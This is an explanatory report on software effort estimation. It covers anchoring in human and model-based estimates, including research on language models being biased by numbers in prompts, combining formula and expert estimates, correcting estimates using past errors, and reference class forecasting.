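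Finally, anchors from earlier projects can remain in the company's records. Suppose past projects would have taken 5 hours per function point with proper testing, but customers named low figures, the teams cut back on testing to meet them, and the records show 4 hours. The formula then gives 120 hours for the clinic's website instead of 150. That estimate may even prove accurate if the team cuts back on testing again.

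Local calibration can correct some of these errors. If a company's estimators always count 30 percent too few function points, and the company calculates its hours per point from those early counts, the hours per point will be just high enough to compensate. This doesn't work if the company's records contain final sizes instead of early counts. It also can't correct for a remark like the clinic's, which affects the count for only one project.

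### A guess of 2 months or 20

Aranda tested anchoring on 23 people, 18 of them graduate students and five software professionals. Thirteen had estimated real projects. Everyone received the same project documents, except for a quotation from a manager at the client. In one version the manager guessed that the project would take about 2 months, in another about 20, and in a third gave no figure. In all three, the manager admitted having no relevant experience and said the client would wait for the participants' estimate. Participants could use software tools and reference books, and typically spent about an hour and a half on the task.

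Aranda then read their explanations and sorted them by the main method they had used. Sixteen had relied mostly on expert judgement and seven mostly on a model, based on either lines of code or function points. The table shows their average estimates in months:

| | Guess of 2 months | No guess | Guess of 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (23 people) | 6.8 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Mostly expert judgement (16 people) | 5.1 | 7.8 | 15.4 |
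| Mostly a model (7 people) | 12.5 | 9.5 | 20.7 |

For the whole group, the high guess roughly doubled the average estimate. The low guess made no significant difference, perhaps because people were already optimistic without it.

Among those who relied on judgement, the average estimate was three times as high after the high guess as after the low one. Among the model users, it was 1.7 times as high. The gap in months was more similar, at 10.3 for judgement and 8.2 for models, so models may have weakened the effect less than the ratios suggest.

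In any case, seven model users are too few to settle the question. We can work out their individual estimates from the averages and standard deviations that Aranda reports. The two who read the low guess estimated 12 and 13 months, the two who read no guess estimated 4 and 15, and the three who read the high guess estimated 10, 24 and 28. Without the person who estimated 10 months, the high-guess average would be 26, and the gap between the high-guess and low-guess averages would be larger for the model users than for the others.

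None of the differences among the model users was statistically significant, but there were too few users for this to be evidence that models removed the anchoring effect. Aranda thought the small sample was a more likely explanation than a weaker effect.

The participants also chose their own methods, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The model users' average estimates were higher in all three conditions. The models may have caused this, or more cautious people may have preferred models. Aranda cites a survey in which less experienced estimators were more likely to use models as their main method. Some participants may even have chosen a method that fitted the impression they got from the manager's guess. A better test would randomly assign people both a method and an anchor, and record the sizes and ratings they entered to show where the anchor had its effect.

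Asking for a range did not eliminate anchoring. Participants could add a margin of error to their estimates, and the average margin was 26 percent in either direction. The low-guess group's ranges still ended at 8.7 months on average, while the high-guess group's started at 12.8 months.

A formula can do better here because the width of its range depends on how much past projects varied, not on how confident somebody feels. For the smallest AT&T project, the 90 percent range ran from about a quarter of the estimate to almost four times it. Such a range would often include the actual effort even if an anchor had made the size count 30 percent too low. But an anchored count still shifts the whole range, and few clients would accept a range that wide.

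### Models as disguised judgement

All this assumes that people who say they use a model really do. In his debate with Boehm, Jørgensen says he has repeatedly seen projects that officially applied a formal model but used it to disguise expert estimation. In *Industrial Use of Formal Software Cost Estimation Models*, Jørgensen and Gruschke propose that this happens frequently. They test this by comparing projects' function point estimates with those the model would have given if applied as prescribed. A large gap would mean that somebody's judgement had influenced the result.

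In Jørgensen's 1997 study, the company's own function point estimates had an average error of 10 percent, compared with 58 percent for the textbook procedure.

The company's version was much more accurate, so disguised judgement can still be good. The estimators probably knew things about the projects that the textbook rules left out. However, when estimators can correct a formula, an anchor can also influence the result, and the estimate may then look more objective than it is.

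An experiment by Kusters and colleagues also suggests disguised judgement. Fourteen project leaders estimated a project that had taken 8 person-months, first by judgement and then with two commercial tools, BYL and Estimacs. According to Jørgensen, the tools' results varied almost as much from leader to leader as the leaders' own estimates did. A tool gives the same result for the same inputs, so the leaders must have entered quite different ones. Jørgensen takes this as a possible sign that they were far from using the tools mechanically.

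Alternatively, the leaders could easily have entered different inputs without aiming for any particular result. They had only three pages of requirements and 14 diagrams to work from, and they probably had little training in the tools.

The leaders made their own estimates first, so these could have acted as anchors. The average BYL result was close to the leaders' own average, as expected if they had steered the tool towards their own figures, but the average Estimacs result was much higher. Estimacs was a proprietary tool with 25 questions, so the leaders may not have been able to tell which answers would lower the estimate. This explanation is speculative, and the experiment covered only one project. The experiment does show that a model can fail to correct a shared misjudgement, since the estimates were on average at least three times too high, with or without a tool.

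### Over-optimism and very large overruns

Over-optimism should be easier to correct than the effect of a single misleading remark, because it affects most estimates in the same direction. A formula fitted to recorded hours reflects how long past work took rather than what people hoped. In MacDonell and Shepperd's study, a regression fitted to the company's other tasks was more accurate than the project managers, who tended strongly to underestimate.

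Models may be especially useful for preventing extreme overruns. In Heemstra and Kusters' survey of Dutch companies, the results for very large projects were:

| Overrun on very large projects | Companies using function points | Companies relying more on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 percent | 33% of projects | 48% of projects |
| Above 100 percent | 0% of projects | 9.5% of projects |

Expert judgement led to small overruns more often, but it also occasionally led to very large ones. A company that could survive many moderate overruns but not a single huge one might reasonably prefer function points.

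However, the zero in the table comes from only 21 projects. If each of those projects had also had a 9.5 percent risk of overrunning by more than 100 percent, there would have been about a 12 percent chance that none of them did. Companies that count function points may also manage their largest projects more carefully, or turn down the riskiest ones.

Jørgensen's 1997 study provides similar evidence. Every error above 30 percent occurred on a project with an expert estimate, and he thought the model's main benefit for the company was avoiding large overruns. But only five projects had function point estimates, so the absence of large errors among them could be due to chance.

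In his review, Jørgensen calls the evidence that models prevent large overruns weak, but says it agrees with common sense, because wishful thinking affects models less than people. He suggests that models may be particularly useful when people are likely to be very over-optimistic. Competitive bidding is one such situation, since a company that badly wants a contract has a reason to believe the work will be easy.

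### Pressure from customers and managers

An anchor can influence people without anyone intending it, but customers and managers also push for lower estimates deliberately. In the debate, Boehm argued that a major advantage of models is that their estimates do not change just because a customer, manager or marketer wants them to. To lower the estimate, somebody has to go on record with a smaller size or a more favourable rating. The two sides can then negotiate over what to build and who will build it, which Boehm preferred to "a contest of wills between self-described experts".

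Jørgensen called the objectivity of models a myth, because experts judge the essential inputs and outside pressure can still affect the estimate through them. He also said expert estimation need not be a contest of wills, and gave Boehm's own Wideband Delphi, a structured procedure for group estimates, as one way to avoid this.

Both arguments have some merit. A manager can still get COCOMO to produce an estimate of 84 person-months instead of 122, but has to claim that the system will have about 22,400 lines of code instead of 32,000. Colleagues can challenge that claim immediately, and anyone can check it once the software exists. When an expert lowers an intuitive estimate by the same amount, colleagues may have no specific claim to challenge.

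Boehm's argument works best when there is an earlier estimate to compare with. If the estimator already knew the client's budget when he first judged the size, he may have written down 22,400 lines from the start and believed it. The record would then show no change and no sign of pressure. Keeping estimates and comparing them with the final sizes, as Boehm recommended, would reveal a general tendency to underestimate size, but only after several projects.

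A company could reduce this risk by having someone who has not heard the client's figure do the size count. Jørgensen proposed the same separation for expert estimates. It may be easier to arrange for a size count, because the person counting needs the requirements but does not need to discuss money or deadlines with the client.

### Numbers in a language model's prompt

Unlike a formula, a language model has no fixed list of inputs, so if the clinic's request includes the words "about 50 hours", the model bases its estimate on text that contains them.

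*Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation* (Çalıklı and Alhamed, 2025) tested whether language models respond like people to one kind of anchor. The study repeated Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik's experiment, in which people gave lower estimates if they first had to say how much work would fit into a week. With the original description of the system, people's median estimate had fallen from 220 hours to 85. The median fell from 2,000 to 120 for GPT-4, from 1,200 to 150 for Llama 3.1 and from 160 to 80 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

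The researchers then built 88 new tasks, each with eight small requirements from open-source projects, and varied the length of the first period. The table shows median estimates in hours for the eight requirements:

| Question | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long will everything take? | 4,000 | 2,850 | 1,000 |
| How much fits into one week (30 hours)? | 150 | 150 | 135 |
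| How much fits into two weeks (60 hours)? | 220 | 195 | 180 |
| How much fits into four weeks (120 hours)? | 360 | 360 | 300 |

Longer periods led to higher estimates in all three models. One way to express the size of the effect is the anchoring index, which is the difference between two groups' estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. It is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimates move as far as the anchors do. For the people in Aranda's experiment who relied on judgement, it was 0.57. Between one week and four, it was about 2.3 for GPT-4 and Llama and 1.8 for Gemini. (The paper gives some higher figures for individual steps, up to 4, but they do not match its own medians.)

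An index above 1 is partly a result of the question, so it is less extreme than it looks. Someone who assumes that two of the eight requirements fit into the first period, whatever its length, will estimate four periods in total and have an index of 4. The students who estimated how long it would take to copy 24 pages by hand had an index of about 1.7, so the models were not very different from people in this respect.

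The anchored estimates were not necessarily worse. An estimate of 4,000 hours for eight small requirements is 500 hours each, which is hard to believe. The study can show that the period changed the estimates, but not which estimates were most accurate, because nobody knew the actual effort.

Wording that contained no number also changed the models' estimates greatly. GPT-4's median of 4,000 hours came from a prompt that said it was a project manager whose company would do the work. When the prompt said it was the developer who would do everything, its median fell to 800 hours. Llama's fell from 2,850 to 1,200 and Gemini's from 1,000 to 300. A formula with the same inputs would have given the same estimate in both cases.

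These three models are now old, and studies of newer ones have used general knowledge questions instead of software tasks. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models 100 questions. For 60 of the questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. For the other 40, they mentioned an irrelevant number before asking the question. For example, they said that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked how much a pelican weighs.

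The anchor clearly changed the answers on 22 to 61 percent of the questions, depending on the model. The smallest model was affected most often. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, were affected least often, at 22 and 25 percent. They were better at ignoring irrelevant numbers than at resisting higher-or-lower questions, which still affected their answers about a third of the time. Huang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the effect, and reasoning helped most, but none of them eliminated it.

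The higher-or-lower questions are more like what happens in software projects, because a client's figure usually concerns the work itself. Such a figure is harder to dismiss than a number from a slot machine, even when the client has no idea how long the work will take.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested more recent models on 50 factual questions. The anchors were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and the prompt described them either as the output of a random number generator or as coming from a reliable source. When the anchors were described as random, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a small average anchoring index. The small model Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95 on a logarithmic scale, meaning that its answers after the high anchor were typically more than twice those after the low one, almost the same ratio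 as between the anchors.

This is encouraging for users of the newest models, but it may not apply to effort estimates. Before the main test, Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer too many of the questions correctly for the planned statistical test of anchoring to make sense. A model can answer such questions without relying on an anchor, but nobody can know in advance how long a website will take to build.

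Asking a model for several estimates and averaging them is not a reliable remedy either. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. A company would therefore have to test this on the model it uses.

Two other studies looked at the probabilities that models assign to possible answers, which can reveal an effect even when the final answer stays the same. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, found that higher anchors mostly shifted these probabilities upwards in six small, older models, but by very different amounts. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a choice of nine answers to each of 100 questions. All four favoured answers closer to the number in a sentence about a slot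 machine than they did when a row of Xs replaced that number.

Owusu and colleagues also traced how the number affected the answer inside the models. Connections between components explained the effect better than individual components did, so there was no single faulty component to switch off. Further training to follow instructions changed which connections mattered most but did not remove the effect. The Qwen model was affected more with this training than without it.

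Çalıklı and Alhamed suggest using anchoring deliberately, by including similar past projects and their actual effort in the prompt. This resembles analogy-based estimation and gives the model an informed number in place of an uninformed one. The past projects would have to be genuinely similar, or they would mislead the model as a client's guess does. Jørgensen thinks the previous year's figure probably acted as an informed anchor for the student teams in Ohlsson's study, whose estimates were fairly accurate.

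The simplest precaution is to delete the client's figure before giving the request to the model. This is easier than shielding a human estimator, who may already have heard the figure in a meeting and can't choose to forget it. A company that isn't sure whether a detail affects the estimate can run the request with and without that detail, in separate conversations, and compare the results. Vaguer hints, such as a client's description of the work as a "minor extension", are harder to remove because someone first has to notice them.

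## Does combining a formula with an expert improve the estimate?

Combining a formula with an expert can improve the estimate, mainly when the two are about equally accurate and tend to make different mistakes. In the few software studies that tried it, the combined estimate was usually about as accurate as the better source, which is useful to a company that doesn't know in advance which source will be better. But a reanalysis from November 2026 found that averaging a good estimate with much worse ones can make it considerably less accurate.

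### Why an average can beat both sources

For the dental clinic's website, the developer estimated 140 hours and her colleague's formula gave 120, so the average is 130. If the job takes 130 hours, each estimate is off by 10 and the average is right. If it takes 150, the developer is off by 10, the formula by 30 and the average by 20. Averaging helps when one estimate is too high and the other too low, but when both are wrong in the same direction, the average is worse than the better estimate.

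Suppose neither source is too high or too low on average. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their errors and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then:

variance of the average's error = (s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂) / 4

The term 2ρs₁s₂ is twice the covariance, which measures how much the two errors vary together. The sum is divided by 4 because averaging halves each error, and halving an error quarters its variance. With equally accurate sources and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is (1 + 1 + 0.6)/4, or 0.65 times that of one source. The square root of 0.65 is about 0.81, so the typical error shrinks by about 19 percent.

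Averaging may still help when one source is worse, up to a point. If the better source's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the weaker source's errors have a standard deviation of k, and the correlation between them is ρ, the average is no better than the better source alone once k² + 2ρk reaches 3. At a correlation of 0.3, this happens when k is about 1.46.

| Correlation between errors | Reduction in error if both sources are equally accurate | Averaging hurts if the weaker source's error is larger by a factor of |
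|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 19% | 1.46 |
| 0.6 | 11% | 1.23 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 1.05 |

A company could instead give the weaker source less weight. With the best possible weights and a correlation of 0.3 between the two sources' errors, the weaker source improves the estimate until its error is 3.3 times the stronger source's. But when its error is twice as large, its best weight is only about 11 percent, and including it reduces the typical error by only 2 percent. The company would also have to estimate that weight from a limited number of past projects, and a small mistake could cancel the gain.

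Averaging a developer's estimate with a formula's doesn't remove a bias they share, whatever weights are used. If both estimates are 30 percent too low, any weighted average of them is also 30 percent too low.

### Combined estimates in the older studies

Four of the sixteen studies in Jørgensen's 2007 review also tested combined estimates. *An empirical study of maintenance and development estimation accuracy* (Kitchenham, Lawrence Pfleeger and colleagues, 2002) used a company's own records, which included estimates that averaged several methods. In the other three studies, the researchers or their participants combined the estimates.

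| Study | Experts | Models | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusters and colleagues, mean estimate (actual effort: 8 person-months) | 28.4 | 27.7, 48.5 | 27.7 |
| Myrtveit and Stensrud, average percentage error | 243% | 127%, 154% | 126%, 136% |
| MacDonell and Shepperd, first test, total error | 296 hours | 241, 254 hours | 214 hours |
| MacDonell and Shepperd, second test, total error | 410 hours | 223, 360 hours | 226 hours |
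| Kitchenham and colleagues, average percentage error | 25% | 44% | 27% |

In Myrtveit and Stensrud's study, 68 professionals estimated a project first unaided, then with the analogy program's estimate, and then with the regression's. Their average error was 243 percent unaided, 126 percent with the analogy program and 136 percent with the regression. Yet according to Jørgensen, the participants on average believed that combining the models with their own judgement had brought no benefit. A company that relied on its staff's opinion of such a tool might therefore abandon one that had roughly halved their errors.

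It is less clear that the people added anything to the models. With the analogy program's estimate, they did better than the program alone, but with the regression's estimate, they did slightly worse than the regression alone. They may simply have moved towards a more sensible number, and taking a second look at the project may also have helped. Myrtveit and Stensrud warned that such results depend on the data set, the treatment of outliers and the participants' expertise, and that neither their findings nor earlier ones were robust enough to generalise.

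MacDonell and Shepperd took a simple average of the project manager's estimate, a regression and an analogy method. In the first test, the average had a total error 11 percent below that of the best single method. In the second, its error was 1 percent above that of the regression, the best single method, but far below those of the other two, which were 360 and 410 hours. MacDonell and Shepperd found little or even negative covariance between the accuracy of the three methods, so when one did badly on a task, at least one of the others tended to do much better.

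MacDonell had a similar result when predicting the effort of individual project stages. According to *Software stage-effort estimation based on association rule mining and fuzzy set theory* (2017), regression alone did not improve the predictions, but regression combined with expert estimates could.

Kusters's project leaders, by contrast, still gave final estimates more than three times the actual effort after combining their own figures with those from both tools.

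Outside software, Blattberg and Hoch recommended "50% model + 50% manager" in the title of a 1990 paper. Jørgensen cites them and Goodwin for the finding that combining a model with judgement was frequently better than using either alone. This fits the lens model, in which formulas lose accuracy because they leave out facts, and experts lose it partly because they are inconsistent.

### One good estimate and three weaker ones

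In their 2026 reanalysis, Ihsine and Ihsine also combined their regression, analogy method and random forest. For Kitchenham's 145 projects, they included the estimate the company had recorded at the time in the combination. They set the combination weights using the projects that fitted the models and tested the combinations on the rest, repeating this over 100 random splits.

The table gives the average size of the log error. The best single source is the one that did best on the projects used to set the weights.

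| Method | Kitchenham (145 projects) | Desharnais (77) | China (499) | Maxwell (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single source | 0.239 | 0.428 | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| Equal weights | 0.455 | 0.403 | 0.732 | 0.504 |
| More weight to sources with smaller errors | 0.318 | 0.402 | 0.731 | 0.508 |
| Best-fitting weights, none negative | 0.250 | 0.401 | 0.733 | 0.530 |

On Kitchenham's projects, averaging the recorded estimate equally with the three models raised the typical error from a factor of 1.27 to 1.58. The equal average did not beat the recorded estimate in any of the 100 splits.

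The three models used only function points here, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.92 with one another. They were almost the same estimate repeated, so equal weighting gave function points 75 percent of the total weight. The models were too inaccurate for averaging to help, even though their errors had a correlation of only 0.31 to 0.34 with those of the recorded estimate, and low correlation favours averaging. The published figures imply that the average of the three models had an error about 2.1 times that of the recorded estimate. At this correlation, a simple average of two sources beats the better one only if the other's error is less than about 1.43 times as large, so counting the three models as one source would still have made the estimate worse. Even the best-fitting weights, which gave the recorded estimate 90 percent, didn't improve the typical error.

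On the other three data sets, every way of combining reduced the average error by 1 to 9 percent. But the 100 splits reused the same projects, and after allowing for this, Ihsine and Ihsine could not distinguish any of the gains from zero. Equal weights still did worse than the best single source in between about a fifth and over a third of the splits. Large gains were unlikely because the models' errors had average correlations of 0.70 to 0.85. Averaging three equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.85 would reduce the error by only about 5 percent.

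Random splits also let a model learn from projects completed after the ones it predicts. When Ihsine and Ihsine used the Desharnais projects completed by 1986 to predict 19 from 1987 and 1988, equal weighting was 1.6 percent worse than the best single source. The best-fitting weights were 5.7 percent better, but 19 projects are too few to put much trust in either figure.

None of these three data sets includes human estimates, so the small gains on them come from combining models with other models. Only the Kitchenham data are relevant to whether a formula can improve an expert's estimate.

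### How the "human" estimates came about

Some of the estimates recorded for Kitchenham's projects were not pure expert judgement, although Ihsine and Ihsine call the estimates human. *Testing the Stationarity Assumption in Software Effort Estimation Datasets* (2020) identifies the company as Computer Sciences Corporation and dates the projects to 1994–1999. Kitchenham and colleagues report that the company made two or more estimates for each project and selected one as the basis for the client's budget. Of the selected estimates, 63 percent were within 25 percent of the actual effort.

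According to Jørgensen, the project manager and an independent estimator discussed which methods suited the project. They usually used two methods for projects below 200 hours and three for larger ones. People in other roles reviewed the estimate. Some estimates were averages of the results from several methods.

Jørgensen and Sjøberg, in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, divided the 145 estimates into 105 produced by expert judgement and 40 produced by tools or structured processes. The average percentage errors of the two groups work out at about 26 and 25 percent respectively, so leaving out the 40 would probably not have changed the reanalysis much.

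The estimates that beat the three models came from a company's whole estimation process, which included several estimates and a review, and some of the company's estimates were already combinations. The reanalysis shows that adding crude formulas to such a process made its estimates worse, but it doesn't rule out that a lone developer could benefit from a second estimate.

The company's own figures, 25 percent for expert estimates and 27 percent for averages of several methods, aren't a reliable test of averaging either, because the projects with only an expert estimate may have been easier.

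### Averaging, adjusting or dividing the work

An average is easy to calculate and hard to manipulate, but it ignores why two estimates differ. Suppose the colleague's count for the clinic left out the link to the patient records. Averaging his estimate with the developer's would only halve the resulting error. An expert who adjusted the formula's estimate could instead add the missing hours.

Experts who adjust a formula's estimates can see too many exceptions, as Professor Glotz's neighbour did in Meehl's example. An expert who adjusts every estimate may remove the consistency that made the formula useful. One precaution is to allow adjustments only for specific facts that the formula leaves out, write down the reasons, and check later whether the adjustments helped.

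An expert can also choose the evidence and leave the calculation to a formula. In Walkerden and Jeffery's experiment, students picked the two past projects most similar to the new one. A formula that calculated the effort from those projects had an average error of 39 percent, compared with 56 percent for the students' own estimates and 46 percent for the best fully automatic method. This agrees with Dawes's view that people choose cues well but combine them badly.

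A formula can also correct an expert's estimates, for example by raising a developer's estimates by 15 percent if her past tasks typically took that much longer than she expected. This works only if the bias is persistent. Ihsine and Ihsine subtracted each source's average past error on the log scale. For the recorded Kitchenham estimates, the typical error went from 0.239 to 0.241, because there was hardly any consistent bias to correct. The correction would have been better suited to the managers in MacDonell and Shepperd's study, who were over-optimistic.

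### Why the expert's number should come first

A formula's estimate can act as an anchor, as a customer's figure can. Suppose the developer would have estimated 140 hours on her own, but she sees the formula's 120 first and settles on 125. Averaging her estimate with the formula's then gives 122.5 hours instead of 130, so her independent estimate of 140 gets an eighth of the weight instead of half.

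Anchoring also makes the formula's and the developer's errors more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging, and it hides disagreement. If the formula gives 120 hours and the developer gives 300, somebody has probably forgotten something or misunderstood the request, and the gap is a reason to find out who. Nobody will check if the developer's estimate has already moved towards 120.

Anchoring can improve an expert's estimate. Myrtveit and Stensrud's professionals probably improved because the models' estimates were better than their own, especially among the juniors. At Kitchenham's company, where the recorded estimates were much better than a formula based on function points, anchoring on the formula would probably have made them worse. A company that doesn't yet know whether its experts or its formula is more accurate can have the expert write down an estimate before seeing the formula's.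 This takes almost no effort, and the company can later use the record to judge how accurate each source is and how much weight it deserves.

The expert's estimate can also become an anchor if the person who fills in the formula's inputs has already seen it, as Kusters's project leaders had. It is therefore better for different people to produce the two estimates and reveal them at the same time.

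In InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen says that estimates must be independent if they are to be combined. He recommends using sources that differ in expertise, background and method. He also thinks a structured discussion afterwards lets people point out work that others have forgotten, which an average can't do. However, the advice about order is based on research into anchoring, and none of the four older studies compared an expert who saw the model first with one who saw it last.

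### Correcting an estimate with past errors

Suppose the developer has records of ten earlier tasks similar to the clinic's website. For each, she divides the actual hours by her estimate. From lowest to highest, the results are 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.10, 1.20, 1.25, 1.40, 1.60 and 2.10.

The median is 1.15, halfway between 1.10 and 1.20, so her tasks typically took 15 percent longer than she expected. Multiplying her 140 hours by 1.15 gives a corrected estimate of 161 hours.

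She can get a range by multiplying 140 by the lowest and highest ratios, which gives 112 to 294 hours. The 10 past ratios leave 11 gaps where a new ratio could fall, with one below the lowest, one above the highest and nine in between. If the new task is like the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall into any of these gaps, so the range has a 9/11 chance, or about 82 percent, of containing the actual effort. She would need 19 past tasks for a 90 percent chance. Her intuitive range of 110 to 190 hours had almost the same lower limit but a much lower upper one.

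The correction to 161 hours is less certain than it looks. Six tasks took longer than she had estimated and three took less time. Even if she had no bias, at least six of nine tasks would run over about a quarter of the time. She also needs to ask whether the cause of the old errors is still there. If two of the overruns came from a technology the team no longer uses, correcting for them would make the new estimate too high.

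Jørgensen and Sjøberg proposed a method of this kind. For each past project, they divide the gap between actual and estimated effort by the smaller of the two, so that an estimate three times too high and one three times too low count as equally wrong. They then drop the most extreme errors on each side, for example 5 percent at each end for a 90 percent range. In their example, the remaining errors range from two-thirds to two and a half times the estimate, so an estimate of 100 hours has a range of 67 to 250. Sometimes the whole range lies above the new estimate, which means that past estimates were nearly always too low and the new one probably needs to go up as well.

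They tested this on Kitchenham's projects, grouping them by size and estimation method, and predicted each project from the others in its group. The 90 percent ranges contained the actual effort 85 percent of the time, and the 60 percent ranges contained it 58 percent of the time.

Jørgensen and Sjøberg also had 13 professionals estimate ten small tasks from another organisation, and told them the actual effort after each one. The table covers ranges for the last five tasks, all meant to contain the actual effort 90 percent of the time. Width is the top of the range minus the bottom, divided by the estimate.

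| Source of the estimate | Source of the range | Contained the actual effort | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Professional's judgement | 68% | 1.3 |
| Professional | Professional's past errors | 82% | 2.8 |
| Regression | Regression's own formula | 80% | 6.0 |
| Regression | Regression's past errors | 80% | 1.6 |

Ranges based on past errors were better calibrated than the professionals' own, even though the professionals had received feedback and been reminded to check how many of their earlier ranges were right. But they were also more than twice as wide. When Jørgensen and Sjøberg narrowed them until they were right 68 percent of the time, the same as the professionals' ranges, their median width was still 1.7, compared with 1.3 for the professionals. The professionals probably had some sense of which tasks were riskier, which a list of past errors doesn't provide. Past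 errors worked particularly well with the regression, whose own formula gave uselessly wide ranges, but the regression results are based on only five tasks.

A team without records could start with a rule of thumb. To get a range, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory advised dividing and multiplying the estimate by 2 once the requirements were specified, and by 1.25 after detailed design. For the clinic's website, using 2 gives 70 to 280 hours. These rules don't account for how accurate a particular team is, so the team's own records should replace them once there are enough.

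### Reference class forecasting

A developer who has no record of her own estimation errors can use other people's. Reference class forecasting starts from the outcomes of similar finished projects instead of the details of the new one. The forecaster chooses the projects, compares their actual costs or hours with the estimates, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. If half of the projects overran by more than 20 percent, an estimate of 1,000 hours must rise to 1,200 to have an even chance of being enough. If one in five overran by more than 60 percent, it must rise to 1,600 to have an 80 percent chance.

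The right adjustment depends on what the company wants from the estimate. A company that used Flyvbjerg's IT projects as its reference class would leave its median estimate unchanged. If it wanted its budgets to cover total spending over many projects, it would have to add 80 percent, because a few projects went far over budget.

Choosing the group also takes judgement. A group limited to very similar projects may be too small to show how bad the worst overruns can be, and a large group may have little in common with the project being estimated. An optimistic manager can also leave out the group's worst failures by arguing that "our project is different".

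There is little direct evidence on how well the method works for software. In the InfoQ article, Jørgensen writes that estimates become more accurate when a company can use similar past projects in this way, but he gives no figures. For reference class forecasting, he cites Flyvbjerg's work on planning in general. The closest evidence from software comes from the tests on Kitchenham's projects, which also used the errors of similar projects to predict each project's range. However, those projects all came from a single company, and a group drawn from many companies would probably fit each company less well.
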